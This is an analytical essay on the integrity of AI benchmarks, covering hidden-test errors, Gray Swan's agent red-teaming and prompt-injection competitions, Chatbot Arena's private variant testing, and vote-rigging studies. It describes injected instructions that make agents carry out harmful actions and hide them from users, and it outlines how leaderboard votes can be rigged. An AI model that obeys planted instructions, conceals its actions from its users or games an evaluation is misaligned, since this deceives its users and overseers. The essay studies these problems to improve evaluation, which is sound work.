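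For most crowdsourced benchmarks, hashes and a fixed release date offer the most benefit for the resources they require. The only substantial requirement is a supply of replacement items, which the organiser would need anyway as old ones leak.

### Errors that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders found many of the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could download it, but they could not check FrontierMath this way. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, 19 months after the test's launch, and says it addressed errors in 42% of problems. The corrected version has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. The GPT-5.4 Pro scores predate the correction.

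This is a serious objection to hidden tests, even when the people who run them mean well. Epoch AI had good reason to want correct problems, but it still missed the errors for a year and a half.

Outsiders can use a public sample from the same pool to estimate how many hidden items are faulty. If AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts are a random draw and outsiders find faults in 10% of them, the rate among the hidden prompts is probably between about 8% and 12%. FrontierMath's 12 public problems are far too few for such a narrow estimate. Even if all 12 were sound and chosen at random, up to 22% of the rest could plausibly be wrong.

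A sample gives the error rate but doesn't identify the faulty hidden items, so someone outside the organisation has to see the hidden items too. Maple and colleagues restrict the prompts, replies and human ratings to authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They report that a member organisation has so far reviewed how the benchmark implements its attacks. The MLCommons working group includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose models AILuminate tests, so an auditor with no model of its own would be more convincing.

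AILuminate's judge needs checking as much as its prompts do. Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge's mistakes the benchmark's largest source of error. Maple and colleagues found that language models acting as judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues publish the judge's error rates but not its component models. They also withhold each model's results for individual hazards, because each hazard has only 24 underlying prompts and they can't yet give a margin of error that includes the judge's mistakes.

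Auditors could check both at once by taking a random sample of a few hundred hidden items, with several models' replies to them, and judging the replies without seeing the official verdicts. They could then publish how often they disagreed with those verdicts without revealing any prompts.

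## Gray Swan Arena: sharing attack data with only some developers

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by making AI agents break their rules. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send emails or buy things. The company has turned two of these competitions into benchmarks. It keeps most of the items from the public, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official prompts, but shares many of them with companies whose models it tests. It has a better reason for secrecy than most organisers, because every item is an attack that has worked on at least one model.

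### Two competitions

In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Gray Swan filtered these with a strict LLM judge and took up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The resulting Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark has 4,700 items out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every combination supplied five attacks.

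Gray Swan planned a private leaderboard for ART so that developers could not tune their models to known attacks. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the competition's co-sponsors, and Gray Swan (2025) announced that co-sponsoring developers would get the full attack dataset.

The later competition covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, and that 8,648 succeeded. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept up to nine attacks per model and scenario, which left 2,679.

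### Who received the attacks

This time Gray Swan shared less with developers. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. Each partner developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The public received 95 attacks and the test environment, including the scenarios and the judging system.

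Gray Swan published how many benchmark items came from each model, so readers can estimate each developer's share. The four open-weight models supplied 957 items, or 36% of the benchmark.

| Developer | Items from its own closed models | With open-weight items added | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 587 | 1,544 | 58% |
| Google | 344 | 1,301 | 49% |
| Anthropic | 337 | 1,294 | 48% |
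| OpenAI | 272 | 1,229 | 46% |
| xAI | 182 | 1,139 | 43% |
| Meta | 0 | 957 | 36% |

These figures assume that Gray Swan handed over every benchmark item from the models concerned. Gray Swan names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as collaborators. It isn't clear whether the other three companies received their shares, or whether Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which make three of the open-weight models, received the attacks on those models.

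Giving a developer the attacks on its own models probably does the benchmark little harm, since those attempts had already passed through the developer's servers. Sharing the attacks on open-weight models is a bigger concession.

Dziemian writes that the held-out portion will protect the benchmark for future tests, but that portion differs by developer. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, 1,113 of the items would be new to all three. If all six companies in the table received their shares, every item would have been seen by at least one of them.

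The held-out items also include near-copies of the shared ones. Even after removing duplicates, Gray Swan found a group of 63 attacks that differed only slightly from each other, so a developer that has trained on a few of them has in effect seen the rest. All 63 came from one person, and together they worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

### Fixing weaknesses without arming attackers

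Those 63 attacks also illustrate the case against publishing the data. Anyone could adapt such a template to attack several companies' products, and the developers might need months to train better models. Sharing the data privately gives them a chance to do so first. The institutes can also use the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the agency will use it to improve its own security tests and advise on the design of future competitions.

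*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) took a less cautious approach and publicly released the dataset from a Microsoft prompt-injection competition, so any researcher can use the attacks to build defences or check the judging for mistakes. With Gray Swan's benchmark, only the partners and two government bodies can do much of that.

The 95 public attacks are a poor substitute for the full set. They all beat Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, but failed on every closed model, so they are unusually weak. Because they aren't a random sample, outsiders can't use them to estimate how much of the rest of the set is faulty. Gray Swan considers them safe to publish because they don't endanger proprietary systems, but people who run Qwen3 VL are still exposed to them.

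These attacks may also pose some risk to closed models. Gray Swan appears to have tried each attack once per model, and attacks often fail on a second try even against the model they originally beat. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each of ten closed models would fail on all ten about 60% of the time.

A more serious problem is that dividing the attacks by model keeps the most useful ones from developers who need them. Only 44 items came from attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition. When Gray Swan tried these on the other models, they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. OpenAI's share does not include them. Sharing them with OpenAI would make its users safer, but the benchmark would lose some of its best items for testing OpenAI's models.

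The organiser cannot avoid this trade-off completely, but it could make it fairer. It could group similar attacks and randomly assign half of the groups to a training set. Any developer could obtain this set on the same security terms, whether or not it had sponsored the competition. The government institutes would keep the other half for testing. The organiser could publish an attack once current models reliably resisted it.

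Someone other than Gray Swan should help decide when that point has come. The company sells automated attack tools and protection for AI agents, and its *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of its platform. Unpublished attacks are valuable to such a business, even if its safety reasons for withholding them are sincere. The two institutes already hold the full set and could review it.

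### What a partner's later score measures

A partner that holds 48% of the benchmark could train its model to resist those items and roughly halve its failure rate without making the model more resistant to new attacks. As with public items, the training might also make the model more resistant to other attacks, and the lower failure rate would then reflect a real improvement.

The institutes could tell these cases apart by testing an old and a new model from the same developer on both portions of the benchmark. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 2% on attacks the developer holds, but only from 10% to 8% on the others, most of the improvement would be specific to attacks the developer had seen. The old model's rates are needed as a baseline because the two portions differ in difficulty. The held-out portion would also have to exclude near-copies of attacks the developer holds.

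No such comparison seems to exist for ART. When Gray Swan first ran it in 2025, most models broke their rules within ten attempts in nearly every scenario. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic said it had retired ART because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Anthropic had co-sponsored the competition that supplied the attacks. The sponsorship doesn't show that Anthropic trained on those attacks, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new ones.

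In a coding test, an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5, both with extended thinking. But the attacker had practised on earlier models, which may have favoured Opus 5.

Other results are less reassuring. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. But when the same model faced professional testers' attacks through a web browser, at least one attack succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attacks succeeded. The browser tasks differed from the benchmark's, so the age of the benchmark's attacks can't explain the whole gap. Still, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

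### Uneven effort and prolific attackers

Pre-training on the items does not affect the competitions' own success rates, but these rates are hard to compare across models. In 2025, participants made about 119,000 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 14,000 on OpenAI's o3, which joined late and faced attackers who had already practised. Seven of the 22 models also remained anonymous at their developers' request, so readers could not match those results to a product.

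The prompt-injection competition included GPT-5.1 only in its last part. It excluded three models from the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen because they could not process images. Those scenarios made a large difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed 16.2% of attempts there and 8.5% overall, the highest rate of any model.

Gray Swan checked whether the models with the highest attack success rates had attracted more attackers and found no sign that they had. The ranking of the models also stayed largely stable during the competition. This is decent evidence that Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, was more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't help much in comparing models whose rates were close.

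The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, made roughly 88% of both the attempts and the successful attacks. If their share of the benchmark is the same, they wrote about 2,360 of its items, an average of 47 each. The limit of nine items per model and scenario does not prevent this concentration, because one person can supply items for many combinations. A limit per person would help, as it would have in Adversarial Nibbler.

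The limit of nine also gives weak models more influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 items and Opus 4.5 only 44, because attackers rarely beat Opus 4.5. A new model that failed on 60% of those 44 strong attacks and 1% of the rest would have an overall failure rate of only 2%. Reporting results by source model would expose this weakness.

The benchmark is also biased against the models its attacks originally targeted, as in Dynabench. Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the benchmark, or about 67 items. The benchmark includes 44 attacks that had already succeeded against Opus 4.5. These worked again at least half the time, so they account for about a third or more of its failures. Gray Swan kept the attacks that had succeeded against each model in that model's test for consistency.

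### New rounds and common items

New rounds add attacks that no developer has trained on. A round in early 2026 used 28 new scenarios, from which Gray Swan and its partners built a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Anthropic replaced ART with this benchmark and published scores for its own models and its competitors'.

| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds |
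|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic cautions that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model in the competition. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while rivals' models may have had some, which if anything helped the rivals. In its account of the test, Anthropic does not mention whether it had received any of the 1,130 attacks beforehand, though it does state that the models in its browser test never saw the environments during training. A company that publishes a comparison with its rivals should disclose which test items each company had beforehand, as far as it knows.

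Scores from different rounds can't be compared directly, since the attacks and scenarios change. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate, for example, varied ninefold across three tests. It failed 0.5% of live attempts in the prompt-injection competition and 2.5% of the benchmark built from that competition. On another Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

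The simplest solution is to run old models on the new items, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. That becomes impossible once a developer withdraws a model, so the organiser also needs to keep some items the same from round to round. For example, model A might fail 10% of one round's items, and a year later model B might fail 6% of the next round's. If A failed 10% of 400 common items and B failed 9% of them, the new round was probably easier. The one-point difference on the common items is within the margin of error of about four percentage points, so there is no good evidence that B is more resistant.

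Developers must not receive the common items, and the organiser should replace a few each round because testing gradually exposes them.

In March 2026, Dziemian announced plans for quarterly updates with new scenarios and the latest models. The first-quarter round had already opened in late February, according to *Last Week in AI Security* (2026). There is no clear sign of a second- or third-quarter round. Gray Swan's news page listed neither in November, but it also omitted the first-quarter round, so this is weak evidence. Gray Swan announced a redesigned Arena and a $300,000 challenge on 20 October. Annual rounds would probably be too slow, since in little more than a year ART went from defeating nearly every model to being of little use for testing Claude.

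## Chatbot Arena: choosing which scores and items count

Chatbot Arena, like Gray Swan, gave some developers far more data than others. It also let them privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. The platform began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena.

### How the public ranks models

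A visitor to the website types a prompt and gets replies from two unnamed models. Once the visitor has voted for one of them, the site reveals the names. Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 17 points should win only 52.4%. The scores at the top are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model at the time beat the one in 20th place 58% of the time. That is a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place, so a small error can move a model several places.

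The ranking measures preference, not safety. In October 2026 Arena added a separate Alignment Index, which comes closer to measuring safety. According to *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026), the index ranks models on unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished tasks. These are serious faults, but the index doesn't cover dangerous advice. Arena (2026) compared 27 models on it over 90,000 sessions with AI agents.

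### Private tests and unequal data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. They also collected random comparisons from the website between January and March 2025 to identify the developers of anonymous models. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

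Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the platform, so they have a stake in the result. But they disclose this, and much of the data is public. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

By their estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4% of the platform's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. One reason is that Arena showed some models much more often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Developers that served their own models also saw every prompt those models received. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could often request only 20% of the data involving their models.

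To measure how useful the data was for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the platform. GPT-4o compared each reply with one from Llama 3.1 8B and judged which was better.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
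|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly, so the gain was fairly specific to Arena's kind of prompt. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, which helps a developer that has the previous month's data. This doesn't prove that a large developer trained on its Arena data, and a model trained on that data might well serve Arena's users better. But its rank would be a weaker measure of how well it served anyone else.

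### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of θ. Each measured score equals θ plus an error due to the limited number of votes. Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of σ.

One variant has a 97.7% chance of scoring below θ + 2σ. The chance that all 27 do is 0.977²⁷, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that at least one variant scores more than two standard errors too high. More generally, if Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is its density, the expected score of the best variant is

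θ + σ ∫ *z* · 27 φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)²⁶ d*z* ≈ θ + 2.0σ.

The developer gains two standard errors without improving anything.

To see how large σ is in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which suggests a standard error of about 11. Collecting four times as many votes would halve the standard error.

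| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain if σ is 11 points | Gain with four times the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 12 |

In practice, variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest-scoring one also selects for real improvements. If the variants' true scores also had a standard deviation of 11 points, the highest-scoring of 27 would score about 31 points above the average variant, and on average half of that lead would be real.

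A developer could do the same with a safety benchmark. If 27 variants all have a true unsafe response rate of 4%, and each answers its own random sample of 1,000 items, the best should score about 2.8%. The gain would be smaller on a fixed benchmark, where every variant answers the same items and scores differ only because of randomness in the replies. The developer could also run ten benchmarks and publish only the three with the best results.

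### Arena's reply

Arena answered the study point by point.

| Claim by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can raise a score by about 100 points | The figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fresh votes remove it |
| Identical copies can get notably different scores | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary noise |
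| Large developers get preferential treatment | Any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere tested more than OpenAI or xAI |
| The policy was undisclosed | Arena has published its rules on unreleased models since March 2024 |
| Fully open-source models get under 9% of the data | Open models get 40.9% if open-weight ones count |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test was ArenaHard, which has fixed prompts and no human votes |

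Arena is right about the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error should be about 6 points and the best of 50 variants should gain about 14, which is close to Arena's figure of 11. The study is inconsistent, reporting a gain of 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from 20 variants in another. Still, 11 points could move a model up three or four places near the top of the leaderboard.

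The reply about identical copies does not address the problem, because a developer who tests many variants and keeps the best is exploiting ordinary noise.

The disagreement about data shares is smaller than it seems. Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%, and Google and OpenAI have large shares either way.

Both sides have a case on secrecy. The rules on unreleased models were public, but Arena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, so the old version presumably did not. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere's private tests were of four variants they submitted as part of the study.

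Arena's objection to the training experiment is also fair. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a model trained to do well on one wouldn't necessarily gain as much on the other.

### The policy in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of 30 April, still lets developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Developers get the results privately, usually after at least 1,000 votes, and can withdraw a variant before then. When a developer releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which answers another complaint. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had all but stopped showing 205 models and had officially retired only 47 of them.

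Whether the preliminary label solves the problem depends on how Arena treats the votes from private testing. If Arena pools them with votes cast since release, a model with 2,000 of each keeps about half of its lucky gain. With 18,000 new votes, it keeps a tenth. Counting only the new votes would remove the bias at once, but the policy doesn't say that Arena does this.

Readers also still can't see how many variants a developer tried or how the others scored. Arena has a commercial reason not to annoy developers, because the intended customers of its paid evaluation service include AI laboratories. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. There is no evidence that this commercial interest has changed any model's rank.

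### Items that suit one developer's model

A developer can also influence a benchmark by supplying items. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 items (10%). A's developer asks its staff to contribute, and they add 100 items that A passes and B fails. A now fails 100 of 1,100 items (9.1%) and B fails 200 (18.2%), so B looks twice as dangerous as A although neither model has changed.

Each new item may be valid, with a sensible scoring rule and a real failure by B. Checkers who review items one at a time would find nothing wrong. This differs from the accidental bias in Dynabench, where the organiser chose the target model openly and its own score suffered.

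There seems to be no documented case of a developer doing this to a safety benchmark. It would be hard to detect if the organiser didn't ask contributors where they worked. It also doesn't require bad intent, since a developer's staff will naturally write items about dangers they have already worked on, and their model will tend to pass those.

The closest evidence is a simulation by Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) in *Leaderboard Hacking*. Using about 100,000 public votes from Arena, they found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 comparisons in that language, all copied from real users' votes. One of Reka's models rose from 33rd to 18th place with extra Hungarian comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with extra Croatian ones.

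The copying probably exaggerates the effect. A language needed only 20 comparisons to qualify, so a model's results in its best language may have been partly luck, and the simulation then repeated those results many times. But when Fleisig and colleagues used broader categories instead, such as whether a prompt involved mathematics or creativity, models still rose by up to 14 places. The researchers did not try any of this on the live leaderboard.

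### False votes

To rig the votes, an attacker must first work out which model wrote which reply. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did this with over 95% accuracy for most models, using a simple program based on which words appeared in the reply. They then simulated an attacker who votes for a chosen model whenever it turns up.

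| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts the attacker must send |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because the chosen model rarely appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that the attacker can instead use nearly every pair, because a vote against a rival lowers the rival's score even when the chosen model isn't in the comparison. In their simulation with 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank, and up to about 27,000 raised one small Microsoft model by 15 places.

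Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes needed to move a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. Arena's main text leaderboard now has over 5 million votes, but a safety benchmark that asked the public to judge replies would have far fewer. If five accounts judged each reply, someone who controlled three of them could decide the result.

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the platform had no defences, nearly all of it for building the program that identifies models. Arena already had some defences and worked with the researchers on more. Limits on each account force an attacker to open many accounts. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, moving a model from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. Requiring a login linked to a phone number or an email address makes each account more expensive, though people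 may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous.

Ignoring repeated prompts may work even better. The attacker would have to prepare a new prompt each time, at about $2.20 each, so moving up one place from fifth would cost roughly $40,000. The defence wouldn't stop a developer from promoting its own model, because the developer could recognise its model's replies from its own logs or a hidden watermark.

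Looking for suspicious voting patterns is less reliable. Huang and colleagues could detect an attacker who voted at random on the other models, but not one who followed the public ranking. Publishing slightly altered scores allowed them to detect the latter too, but made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone.

As of January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. That is mildly reassuring, though a careful attack would be hard to notice.

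### Remedies

Registering tests in advance is the most direct safeguard against selective disclosure. The developer names the version it intends to release, and the organiser commits to publishing that version's result, good or bad. Developers can still test privately during development, but on separate items. This works only if the organiser runs the test, because if anyone can download a safety benchmark, a developer can privately run it on 27 variants and register the one that scores best.

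Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and suggest a limit of three variants per developer at a time. Arena argues, correctly, that private testing helps developers find their best models. A limit of three would still leave an expected gain of 0.85 standard errors, so Arena would need to combine it with publication or a fresh test.

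Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can benefit from entering the same model several times even when every entry appears on the leaderboard, because each copy is another chance to come first. They propose making developers rank their own models beforehand. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. If Cohere had ranked the copy that scored 1052 above the one that scored 1069, both would have received 1052. With the opposite ranking, the higher-scoring copy would have kept its 1069. Either way, the copy ranked second does not raise the developer's best score.

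Organisers should ask people who contribute items to declare their employer and any payments from developers. They shouldn't ban developers' staff, who know about failures that outsiders have never seen. Limiting the number of items per person isn't enough, since 100 employees of one company could add one item each. In the example, a limit of ten items per employer would narrow the gap between the two figures, from 9.1% and 18.2% to 9.9% and 10.9%.

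The organiser can then recalculate the results without each group of contributors in turn. Leaving out the 100 items from A's developer brings both models back to 10%. For comparison, the organiser should also leave out 100 items at random, which would usually keep the gap at about nine points. Fleisig and colleagues ran this kind of check on Arena's data to measure how much each family of models affected the others' ranks. Removing one family moved some models by up to four places, and random removals accounted for only part of that. Close results need particular care because *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing very few votes can change which models lead.

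A large change shows that one group has a lot of influence, but not that it cheated. If A's developer is based in Nairobi and its staff wrote 100 good items in Swahili, B may really be less safe for Swahili speakers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into categories, such as languages, and giving each category equal weight. An organiser who fixes those weights before the items arrive can accept all 100 Swahili items without letting them decide the overall score.
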